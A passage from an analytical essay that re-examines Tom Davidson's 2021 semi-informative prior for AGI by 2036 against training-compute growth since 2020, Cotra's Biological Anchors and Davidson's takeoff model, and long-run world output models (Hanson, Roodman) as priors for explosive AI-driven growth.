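| Evolutionary anchor | 20 | 2.5 | 13% | 16% | 22% |

These figures come from the formula, and Davidson's published results for $100 million and $100 billion are within about a percentage point of them. The evolutionary anchor implies that AGI is harder than the other anchor does, yet it gives the higher forecast because failures are counted from a later date, which affects the result more than the comparison with evolution does. If failures were counted from 1956 with the same chance of success per trial, its forecast would fall from 13% to 8%.

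Davidson gives AGI only a 50% chance of arriving by the time developers have matched all the computation in evolution. He wanted a conservative assumption, but he also couldn't go much higher because of the mathematics of his distributions. Their tails are so long that a forecaster who is confident of AGI by some very large amount of computation must also expect it at a much smaller amount. For example, someone who starts at 10²⁰ FLOP and is 90% confident of AGI by 10⁴⁰ has to give it more than a 50% chance by 10²³.

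For readers who do think evolution's computation would almost certainly be enough, he suggests spreading the probability evenly over the factors of ten (a log-uniform distribution). He reserves 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more than 10⁴¹ FLOP, which leaves 4% for each of the 20 factors of ten from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹. Removing those already passed by 2020 raises the rest to about 4.5% each. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 15% with spending of $100 million and about 28% with $100 billion.

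Davidson leaves out the combination of the lifetime anchor and the late start. That combination would put half the probability between 10²¹ and 10²⁴, a range of only three orders of magnitude, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 30% to 50%. He thinks such speculative premises can't support that much confidence. This is sensible, but it means he chose which models to include partly by what he thought of their answers.

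He gives equal weight to the exchange-rate method, the two anchors and the log-uniform distribution, and to conservative and aggressive spending, which produces an average of 15%. Only about half of the increase from 4% to 15% comes from including growth in computing power in the original prior. The rest comes from the biological comparisons and the late start that goes with two of them.

### Weighing the rules against each other

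In his overall estimate, Davidson gives 30% of the initial weight to calendar-year trials, 30% to research trials, 30% to compute trials and 10% to AGI being impossible. He splits the 30% for compute into 5% for the exchange-rate method, 10% for the lifetime anchor and 15% for the evolutionary anchor. He drops the log-uniform distribution at this stage.

A prior over rules of this kind is called a hyperprior. Its weights date from before the research began, so the forecaster has to update them on the absence of AGI in 2020. Davidson at first thought this update was optional, but he uses the example of a button to explain why it is necessary. Suppose Alex thinks there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, and a 50% chance that each press has a 50% chance of making one. If Alex never changes these weights, every press has a 25% chance of making a sound, and the chance of at least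 one sound in three presses is 58%. That contradicts the 50% chance Alex gives to the button never making a sound. Silence after the first press should have made Alex more confident that it never does.

The table applies the same reasoning to AGI, using the formulas above and spending of $1 billion.

| Rule | Initial weight | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight after 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
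| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4.2% |
| Research | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8.0% |
| Compute, exchange rate | 5% | 61% | 4% | 8.8% |
| Compute, lifetime anchor | 10% | 51% | 7% | 11% |
| Compute, evolutionary anchor | 15% | 89% | 18% | 16% |
| AGI impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

Each new weight is the initial weight times the chance of no AGI by 2020, rescaled so that the new weights add up to 100%, apart from rounding. With these weights, the weighted average of the last column is 7.4%. Davidson's calculation gives 7.5%, and he reports 8%.

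Without updating the initial weights, the average would have been 7.6%, so the update makes little difference here. It reduces the weight on the lifetime anchor, because that anchor gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2020, and somewhat increases the weight on the evolutionary anchor. The 10% assigned to impossibility lowers the average by about one percentage point.

The update matters much more when a rule made AGI by 2020 very likely. For example, a forecaster might start with half the weight on calendar years and half on compute trials with a one-to-one exchange rate and $100 billion of spending. Sixty-four years without AGI then reduce the weight on the compute rule from 50% to 23% and the forecast from 13% to 8.3%.

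Davidson gives a stranger example in replies to comments on *Report on semi informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing the work. Someone who starts with 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on Laplace's rule would be more than 90% sure by 2020 that AGI is impossible, and would give it less than a 2% chance of arriving by 2036. Replacing Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2 with 1/100 raises that chance to 6.3%, so a forecaster who thought AGI was less likely in 1956 would think it more likely in 2020.

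The update is valid only if the initial choices do not already reflect the failures. Davidson admits in the same discussion that knowing AGI had not arrived may have influenced his range for the first-trial probability, in which case the range is too low.

Anyone who accepts the inputs has to accept much of this. The 8% for research follows arithmetically from 1/300, a 4.3% baseline and 11% growth. The compute figures follow in the same way from the exchange rate, the spending and the start date, and the change in weights after 2020 follows from Bayes' rule. The initial weights, however, are based on intuition, as Davidson says. So are the choice of 4.3% over 8.6% and the decision to put half the weight within compute trials on a late start.

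The choices made by intuition strongly affect the forecast. The evolutionary anchor starts with 15% of the weight and supplies nearly two fifths of the final probability. A reader who accepts Davidson's reference classes but finds the comparison with evolution unhelpful should drop that anchor and scale up the other weights, which lowers the forecast from about 8% to 5.5%. Davidson writes that he doesn't literally believe any of the biological hypotheses, though he finds them useful as anchors. Epoch AI considers the reference classes and the upward adjustments from research and compute trials the most important part of the framework.

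His low estimate of 1% uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, leaves out compute trials and includes a 20% probability that AGI is impossible. His high estimate of 18% uses a first-trial probability of 1/100, assumes spending of $100 billion and puts most of the weight on a late start. He considers both estimates quite extreme because each requires several independent assumptions to push the result in the same direction.

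### Evidence left out of the 8%

Davidson meant the 8% as a starting point, and he names four kinds of evidence that should lead a reader to adjust it. He doesn't give a likelihood ratio for any of them.

The gap between existing systems and AGI should lower the forecast for the next few years. In 2021 no AI system could run a company, write a novel or carry out scientific research as people do, and he didn't think progress was fast enough to close the gap within a few years. How far to lower the forecast depends on the size of the gap, the pace and steadiness of progress, and how confident the reader is in judging them. His closest estimates are the 4.6% for readers who rule out AGI by 2025, or about 4% for those who rule it out until the end of 2028, according to his replies on *Report on semi informative priors for AI timelines*. But these figures treat AGI as impossible up to a certain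 date and don't change the chances after it. A wide gap in 2021 would presumably also make AGI less likely in 2029, and fast progress would make it more likely.

Surveys of AI experts gave higher probabilities of AGI in the coming decades than Davidson did. He says readers should decide how far to move towards the survey estimates based on how much they trust them.

Cotra's model, which estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and when developers could afford it, also gave slightly higher probabilities. It is only partly new evidence, because Davidson's compute trials already use her forecasts of prices and spending and her evolution-based estimate of the computation required. Someone who gave compute trials a lot of weight should therefore move less towards her conclusions than someone who relied on calendar-year trials.

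Economic trends could raise or lower the forecast. In many economic models, machines that can replace human workers make the economy grow faster. American income per person has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, which is some reason to doubt that such an acceleration is coming. But models fitted to the much longer record of world output predict that growth will speed up greatly this century.

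## Whether the 2021 estimates gave too little weight to the growth of computing power

Davidson's compute trials depend on a forecast of the largest training run in 2036. At the prices he expected by then, $100 million would buy a run of about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $1 billion 6.5 × 10²⁷, and $100 billion 6.5 × 10²⁹. To reach these sizes from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the largest run would have to grow each year by a factor of 1.6, 1.9 or 2.5, respectively.

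### The largest runs since 2020

Actual growth was much faster. In Epoch AI's table of training runs, OpenAI's GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 and xAI's Grok 4 used 5.0 × 10²⁶ in July 2025. The record rose about 1,600-fold in the five years up to Grok 4, or by a factor of 4.2 a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a slightly higher factor of 5 a year for the leading language models since 2020. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line through twelve models going back to 2012 and gets a factor of 3.5 a year, which is still well above Davidson's aggressive case.

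By July 2025, the computing power used for the largest known training run had grown by 3.2 orders of magnitude, nearly all of the 3.3 that the $100 million case allowed until 2036. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed that run, Grok 4, as the largest known, so no known run had exceeded the limit in even the lowest of the three cases.

Developers have had enough computing power to pass it since about the end of 2025. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that a Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. The $100 million case equals 31 such runs, which would take the data centre about six weeks. Lee expects another Microsoft site to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027, enough to complete the $1 billion case in about six weeks too.

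The table gives two dates for each case. The first extends the fivefold trend from Grok 4, and the second assumes that growth resumed only in September 2026.

| Davidson's case for 2036 | Largest run, FLOP | Trend continued from July 2025 | Growth resuming in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 6.5 × 10²⁶ | September 2025 | November 2026 |
| $1 billion | 6.5 × 10²⁷ | early 2027 | spring 2028 |
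| $100 billion | 6.5 × 10²⁹ | end of 2029 | early 2031 |

Most of the error was in spending. Davidson's $1 billion case needs the cost of the largest run to grow by a factor of 1.4 a year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that it has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year since 2020, which would put single runs above $1 billion by 2027. Spending probably passed the level in Davidson's $100 million case around 2024, since *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 as $41 million. Davidson was closer on prices, expecting a dollar to buy about 33% more computation each year, while Epoch AI measures an increase of 49% a year for AI chips since 2023.

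The fivefold trend will be hard to sustain. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so the largest runs can stay on trend only if they use a growing share of the world's chips or last longer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects run length to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027.

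Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that computing power will grow 4.6 times a year until 2030, ending with a $200 billion computing cluster, and that investment will grow much more slowly after that. In its conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion per cluster. Even then, the largest run would exceed Davidson's $100 billion case in about 2035 through cheaper chips alone, if chips kept improving at 49% a year.

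### What faster growth does to the forecast

Davidson's exchange-rate method puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at D/(45 + D), where D is the number of factors of ten by which the largest run grows after 2020. In his $1 billion case, D is 4.3. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had known what would happen up to 2025 and had used Epoch AI's central projection for later years. The largest run would grow by 3.2 factors of ten by 2025 and 3.0 more by the start of 2030. If investment then rose 20% a year and chips improved 49% a year, it would grow by another 1.8 by the end of 2036, making D about 8.

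| Growth in the largest run after 2020 | Exchange-rate method | Lifetime anchor | Evolutionary anchor | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 factors of ten (Davidson's $1 billion case) | 8.8% | 11% | 16% | 7.4% |
| 8 factors of ten (observed, then projected) | 15% | 18% | 26% | 9.9% |
| 10 factors of ten | 18% | 22% | 31% | 11% |

The last row is close to an upper limit on the effect of growth in computing power. Growth by ten factors of ten would mean a run of 3 × 10³³ FLOP. At the prices Davidson expected for 2036, that run would cost about $460 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Even then, the exchange-rate method would give AGI only an 18% chance. A nearly perfect forecast of computing power would have raised the overall estimate by two and a half percentage points.

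The weights on the different kinds of trial made more difference. Davidson favoured research and compute trials for using more information about AI, but discounted them for involving more speculation. He found the two reasons about equally persuasive and gave each kind of trial the same weight. If he had given all the weight to compute trials, and kept the balance among the three compute rules as it stood after 2020, his $1 billion case would have given 14%. A D of 8 would have given 23%.

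The width of the prior mattered even more. Under the exchange-rate method, the probability of AGI reaches 50% only when D is 45, which means a training run of 3 × 10⁶⁸ FLOP. At 10⁴¹ FLOP, Cotra's estimate of the computation done over all of evolution, the method gives AGI only a 28% chance. A reader could already have found this implausible in 2021.

The same growth raises the probability of AGI far more under narrower priors. With a D of 8, the log-uniform distribution that Davidson dropped from his overall estimate gives about 36%. The lifetime anchor with a late start, a combination he left out altogether, gives 59%. But that combination also implied a 37% chance of AGI by the time the largest training run reached the size of Grok 4, and the fact that AGI didn't arrive is some evidence against it.

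The forecast of growth in computing power was the clearest mistake, but it affected the estimates least. Correcting it raises the exchange-rate method's estimate from 9% to 15%, while changing the shape of the prior can move that 15% to anything up to 59%. The choice of prior is also much harder to settle with data.

Even with gains in algorithmic efficiency included, the wide prior still gives a chance of AGI by 2036 of just under 30%. Davidson's compute trials count physical operations and leave those gains out. This estimate adds a threefold gain in efficiency every year to fivefold annual growth in computing power until 2036, which raises D to almost 19. It also ignores all algorithmic progress before 2020, which would otherwise count as further failures and lower the estimate.

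Another problem is that these trials count only new records in training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 used more data in its initial training than any other model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspected that it lacked other developers' algorithmic improvements. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP across all stages of training. A commenter replied that the largest of them may have used more. Any model that did stay below 10²⁶ adds no trials under Davidson's definition, because Grok 3 and Grok 4 had already set higher records.

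Total effort kept growing in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that presumably goes on serving customers, but developers also use a lot of computation for experiments on how to train the next model. The size of the largest training run has therefore become a poor measure of total effort.

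### The years without AGI

AGI had not arrived by 2025, so Davidson's reduction from 8.0% to 4.6% now applies. But the 4.6% is still based on his original forecast of computing power. With the growth observed up to 2025 and the same projection as before, his rules and weights give about 6% for AGI between 2026 and 2036, down from the 9.9% in the table.

Fast growth in computing power has a perverse effect in this calculation, because each tenfold increase that passes without AGI counts as a failure. A forecaster who used the exchange-rate method and still expected a $1 billion run in 2036 would now give AGI by that date a 2.3% chance, down from 8.8% in 2020, because developers have already used up three quarters of the growth that this case allowed. AGI was also more likely to arrive by 2025 under the compute rules than under the calendar rules, so its absence shifts some weight from computing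 power to calendar years, even though AI improved about as quickly as someone who thought computing power drives progress would have hoped.

The calculation would give the same answer if no AI system had improved on GPT-3. By early 2026, AI systems could complete coding tasks that take people most of a working day. Redwood Research has since described them finishing very large software projects when the results are easy to check. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (systems trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024. Among models without such training, the rate was 6 points a year.

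This does not mean that AGI in Davidson's sense has arrived. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its staff's work. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on the index. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. But a system that fails such a test is very different evidence from one that nobody would think of testing that way.

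Cancelling the effect of the missing years, which means raising the estimate from 4.6% back to 8.0%, requires a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. A forecaster would have to think that AI systems as good as those of 2026 were 1.8 times as likely to exist by now if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it is not, which seems easy to accept. Anyone who adopted the 4.6% in 2021 because AI systems were weak should now count their improvement as evidence for AGI by 2036.

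### Biological Anchors and the takeoff model

Two other forecasts depended much more directly on how fast computing power and algorithms would improve. Biological Anchors, Cotra's 2020 model of when developers could afford to train a transformative system, gave a median date in the early 2050s, though she moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. In 2023 Davidson published a model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing all of it. He extended Cotra's approach by letting AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

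Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compared both forecasts with data that Epoch AI had collected since, drawing on John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. They were close on spending and the price of computation, but far off on algorithms. They had assumed that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance would fall by a factor of about 1.3 each year, and it fell by a factor of about 3.

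Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used for his exchange rate. In that study, training a system to match a 2012 image classifier took 44 times less computing power after seven years, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative system, for two reasons. Researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative system that doesn't exist yet, and such a system might need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement.

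Both reasons were sensible, but both moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Alexander cites later research in which the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching an old classifier is an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains, while the most advanced systems left much more room for improvement. Most of the error, though, came from relying on a single benchmark. On a logarithmic scale, using the study's rate without the adjustment would have closed less than a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3.

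The 10.7 figure combines a threefold gain from algorithms with 3.6-fold annual growth in computing power, and on those numbers algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall. Epoch AI now reports fivefold growth in computing power for the leading language models, which would lower the share due to algorithms to about three fifths.

The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 3, and adds an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements made after the initial training contribute another factor of 3. Algorithmic progress is also hard to separate from growth in computing power, because some algorithms give large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence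 explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress would then be a result of larger runs.

Alexander writes that Davidson's takeoff model gives AGI in 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox made two changes. One of them, using Epoch AI's growth rates, moved the date at which AI could do all economically valuable work from 2040, the default in the online version of the model, to late 2034. A rough calculation supports this shift. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6, progress that would have taken from 2023 to 2043 takes about 11 years.

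Crox also cut the effective compute needed for full automation about 5,000-fold, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP measured against the algorithms of 2022. He judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then used Davidson's estimate of the additional effective compute needed to get from there to 100%. This change alone moved the date to 2032. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. The 2030 figure is an average that also reflects faster and slower scenarios.

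So the correction to growth in computing power accounts for only about half of the shift. The rest depends on the 2.5%, which Crox admitted was hard to ground in data. That figure is a judgement about what AI systems could do, and Davidson's 2021 prior leaves out that kind of evidence.

It is also too early to judge the 2030 date. Forecast growth rates can be compared with what happened, but AGI has not arrived. Alexander tests the corrected model by whether it matches what informed people now expect, and those people have seen the same data. Crox's aggressive scenario, in which AI automates all tasks by the end of 2026, has nearly failed already. His conservative scenario gives 2035.

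Alexander also revisited the critics of Biological Anchors. The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that an elaborate model could depend on one or two roughly guessed inputs, and had mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that Cotra's fixed values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to the early dates that many forecasters now consider most likely.

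Cotra's model had almost the opposite weakness to Davidson's 2021 estimates. It responded strongly to growth in effective compute but treated a poorly known growth rate as if it were known. Davidson's estimates would barely change even with a very large error in growth, because his prior was so uncertain about how much computation AGI needs.

### Evidence a prior may leave out

Davidson could reply to much of this that a prior is meant to leave such evidence out. That is a good answer for the impressive abilities of GPT-4 and its successors, which should change the reader's posterior rather than a prior calculated in 2021.

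Davidson's isolated forecaster receives a report on the growth of computing power every year, so a forecast of that growth belongs in the prior. All three of Davidson's cases assumed that the growth would slow sharply, although the recent trend was steep and he noted that spending was rising quickly. Epoch AI later found that the computation used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2022.

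Growth had to slow eventually, because fourfold growth until 2036 would have led to a training run costing about $200 trillion at the prices he expected. But the slowdown did not have to start immediately, and his central case reached $1 billion about nine years later than the current trend does. He could have included a case in which the boom lasted another decade and then ended. As the table shows, this would have changed his overall estimate of 8% by only a few points. The omission mattered more for readers who used the spending cases to predict how large training runs would become.

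This defence also does not cover the width of the prior, because that was a judgement Davidson made in 2021 about how hard AGI might be. He defends the width by arguing that forecasters were deeply uncertain. That justifies a wide distribution, but hardly one in which AGI probably needs far more computation than evolution did.

Davidson also says his method isn't useful for predicting the release of the next iPhone if the company has announced the date. More generally, he thinks it loses much of its value when people can measure what fraction of a project is done and how fast it is progressing, or when the project has clear precursors that would appear well before its completion. In 2021 nobody had a widely accepted measure of progress towards AGI. Forecasters now have several candidates, including the length of the tasks AI systems can complete and their performance on real office work.

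These measures show how fast AI is progressing better than they show how far it is from AGI, as Crox's 2.5% illustrates. A forecaster can still learn far more from them than from the fact that AGI has not arrived. In late 2026, the 2021 calculation is best used as a starting point, as Davidson described it, with the figure for computing power updated. Quoting his 8% or 4.6% as a current forecast assumes that five years of evidence about AI systems has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that it should not change the forecast.

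## World output since 10,000 BCE as a prior for explosive growth from AI

Davidson's estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 leaves out some evidence, including economic growth. If machines that can replace human workers would make the economy grow much faster, strong reasons to rule out such an acceleration this century are also reasons to doubt that those machines will be built this century. Growth is usually measured by gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It is growing at about 3% a year, and growth counts as explosive at 30%.

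Annual growth in world output first exceeded 0.03% in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021). The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. If the third had shortened by the same factor, growth would have reached 30% around 1940. It didn't, so forecasters who use this record need a better description of it than this simple extrapolation.

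### A sequence of growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson divides history into a few long periods, each with its own steady growth rate. He fits this model to estimates of world output going back two million years. In the version he prefers, output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when they lived by farming, and it will double every 6.3 years once industry has fully taken over.

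Each change of growth mode, including the earlier one from the growth of animal brains to hunting, shortened the doubling time by a factor of roughly 150 to 240. Another change of that size would make the world economy double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

To estimate when the next growth mode might begin, Hanson assumed that output grows by a similar amount in each mode before the next one starts. The next mode should have started in 1976 or 1996 based on hunting and farming, and would start in 2072 based on animal brains. A different way of counting growth within a mode gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. These dates rest on three past cases, one of which is not economic. Hanson writes in his abstract only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

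Hanson also tested the method using only the data up to 1900. His preferred model then predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold. The model got the industrial doubling time almost exactly right, but put the midpoint of the change to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates.

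Growth since then provides another test of Hanson's formula. The formula sets growth at the midpoint of a change to the average of the old and new rates, which gives about 5.5% in 2020 and still rising. Actual growth is well below that. Hanson's data do allow for better and more varied goods, but this adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year.

### Growth that rises with output

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes the same history as a single process in which a larger economy grows faster. Without randomness, the main part of his model is

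dY/dt = sY^(1+B),

where Y is world output, t is time, s is a constant and B describes how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. Dividing by Y gives a growth rate of sY^B. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is positive, growth speeds up as output rises. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, which means that the growth rate doubles each time output grows about 3.5-fold.

Any positive B sends output to infinity in finite time. With a B of 0.55, each doubling of output takes only 68% as long as the one before. If the first takes nine years, the next take about six, four and three, and an endless series of them adds up to only 28 years. Solving the equation gives

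growth rate = 1/[B(T − t)],

where T is the year in which output becomes infinite. Halving the time left until T doubles the growth rate.

The economic reason for a positive B is that any number of people can use an idea at once. Duplicating every worker and machine doubles output. If technology doubles too, all the workers and machines can use it, and output quadruples. In an example from *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), people invest enough to double every input, including technology, in one generation, and output rises from 1 to 4. They then have four times as much to invest, so the inputs triple in the next generation and output reaches 36.

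The full model adds two terms:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW.

Here δ is a constant rate of gain or loss, dW is a random shock and σ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman wanted to allow for events such as plagues and lucky inventions, and he hoped randomness would make infinite output possible rather than certain.

He fitted the model to a series that starts in 10,000 BCE, with four million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion, in 1990 dollars. The median year for output to become infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years, and Davidson reports a median of 2043 for the first year of growth above 30%. Even allowing for randomness, the chance in the fitted model that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

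That tiny number is calculated assuming the model is correct, and Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He thinks the result shows that the world economy is unstable and could either surge or collapse. In a related model with several inputs, he added natural resources that growth uses up, and output took off and then crashed almost to zero.

The model fits the long record well but the last two centuries badly. Roodman refitted it repeatedly, each time using only earlier data, and checked where the next figure fell in its predicted range. Output was above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913. The four figures from 1990 to 2019 were all between the 20th and 30th percentiles, according to Davidson. If shocks were independent, as the model assumes, the chance of three results in a row above the 90th percentile would be 0.1%, and the chance of four in a row below the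 30th would be 0.8%. Picking out runs after seeing the data exaggerates how unlikely they are, but growth clearly stays above or below the model's trend for generations.

Roodman's model predicts that growth will return to its long-run trend immediately. Its median forecast for growth in 2020 was about 7%, twice the average of the previous two decades. The predicted date of the explosion has also moved later, from a median of 2031 with data up to 2000 to 2047 with data up to 2019.

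An earlier forecast of this kind has failed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a similar curve for world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by about half.

### Starting from the last 150 years

A forecaster who starts from the steady growth of American income per person since 1870, about 1.8% a year, expects similar growth for the rest of the century. In a 2018 survey by Peter Christensen and colleagues, economists' combined forecast for annual growth in world output per person up to 2100 had a mean of 2.1% and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. No economist gave more than a 10% chance that growth would average above 6%. Davidson infers that they thought explosive growth had much less than a 1% chance, but the survey did not ask about it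 directly and had shown them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000.

Some statistical models fitted to the same period put explosive growth more than 25 standard deviations from the mean. These models assume that growth always returns to a fixed average, so they would give explosive growth almost no probability even if the data showed a clear acceleration. Roodman's model has the opposite bias, because it predicts an eventual explosion if growth has risen on average over the period.

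The table shows how much the forecast depends on the data and method.

| Data and method | Forecast of growth above 30% a year |
|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE, Roodman's model | Median 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065 |
| The same data, adjusted to start from recent growth and give older data less weight | Median 2093, with a 10% chance by 2036 and a 15% chance of never |
| Output since 1600, Roodman's model | No more than a 50% chance by 2100 |
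| Growth since 1900, survey of economists | Well under a 1% chance by 2100 |

Davidson made the adjustment in the second row. He started from the current growth rate and looked at how that rate had changed in the past each time output rose by 60%. The starting rate strongly affects when the growth formula predicts that output will become infinite. With a B of 0.55 and actual growth of 3.5% in 2020, this happens after 1/(0.55 × 0.035), or 52 years, in 2072. With growth of 2%, the rate for income per person in the richest countries, it takes 91 years.

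A forecaster has to choose a reference class before calculating anything. Davidson would put more weight on the recent record when forecasting the next few years, and more on the record since 10,000 BCE when forecasting later decades. This is a reasonable compromise, but a theory of why growth accelerated and then stopped accelerating would be a better guide than either record.

### The loop that population broke

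Davidson theorizes that for most of history, more output led to more people. Larger harvests fed larger families, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. From about 1880, families in the richest countries had fewer children as they became richer, a change economists call the demographic transition. Output still paid for machines and research, but it no longer increased the population.

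Without that link, the remaining feedback was too weak to keep growth accelerating. An extra machine adds little if nobody is free to run it, and new ideas become harder to find. Growth stayed steady because the number of researchers kept rising. Davidson thinks there is a 75% chance that a theory of this kind explains modern growth. Such a theory implies that growth will slow this century, because population growth is slowing.

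If AI systems and robots could do every job at a lower cost than a person, firms could spend their extra income on more of them, and the workforce would again grow with output. Restoring this link would make Roodman's model relevant again. But the model can't predict when that will happen, because the link is already built into it, so its date of 2047 is poor evidence about when AGI will arrive.

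Davidson uses a standard growth model to show how much automation matters. Let α be capital's share of output, β labour's share and f the fraction of labour's tasks that machines have taken over, with the rest of output going to a fixed resource such as land. If the number of workers stays the same and the productivity of capital rises at rate g, output eventually grows at

(α + fβ)g/(1 − α − fβ).

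If α is 0.3, β is 0.6 and g is 2% a year, output grows by 0.9% a year with no automation, 3% with half the tasks automated, 10.5% with nine tenths and 18% with all of them. Automating the last tenth of the tasks adds more to growth than automating the first half.

Even with full automation, growth doesn't reach 30% in this example unless technology also improves faster. Davidson expects that it would, because AI systems would also do research. He also cites a model by Hanson in which computers replace all human labour, their productivity doubles every two years, and growth rises from 4.3% to 45%.

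### How Davidson reached 30%

In the main text of his report, Davidson gives explosive growth this century a probability of more than 10%. He multiplies the probability that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time (more than 30%) by the probability that explosive growth follows (more than a third). An appendix gives his actual estimate, about 30%.

That estimate starts with the probability that by 2080 AI can do any job that a top-quality worker could do remotely. Davidson took a weighted average of three figures: 50% from Cotra's model of the computation needed (weight 0.7), 45% from a survey of AI experts (0.15), and 15% from his own AGI report (0.15). The result is 44%, which he rounds to 45%.

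He gave an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth, mainly because most of the growth theories he found convincing imply it. He also gave a 25% chance that an unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it, which lowers the 80% to 60%. Multiplying 45% by 60% gives 27%. A 2% chance of explosive growth without such AI adds about one percentage point.

Very little of Davidson's 30% probability of explosive growth comes from a base rate. He used the record of world output to help choose between theories of growth, but his forecast depends mostly on when he expects AI to be able to replace workers. If his other numbers stay the same, a 15% chance of such AI by 2080 gives an 11% chance of explosive growth, and a 90% chance gives 54%. Large changes in AI timelines since 2021 should therefore move this forecast more than any ordinary growth figure.

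Davidson admits the 60% could be too low and says he would have picked something like 75% if he had not split it into parts. He also says that on another day his overall estimate might have been as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

### Objections to the historical argument

The oldest figures are mostly guesswork. Roodman had estimates of income per person for only a few dates before 1500, and filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. The population figures are also uncertain, by as much as 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. When he moved every figure to the top or bottom of its range, the median explosion year changed only to 2043 or 2050.

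This test shows that the date depends little on the level of ancient output, but not that growth was already speeding up, because moving all the figures in the same direction mostly preserves the shape of the curve. Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, who studied this question at greater length, suggests that growth rose in a single slow step between 1500 and 1900.

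If *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (Garfinkel 2020) is right, the long record contains one or two accelerations, and there is no smooth trend to extend. A commenter in the paper's online discussion replied that it lacks an explicit statistical model for judging how well each description fits, and made the same complaint about Hanson and nearly all other work on the subject. Past accelerations also leave open whether there will be another, so Garfinkel's objection supports uncertainty better than it supports a forecast of steady growth.

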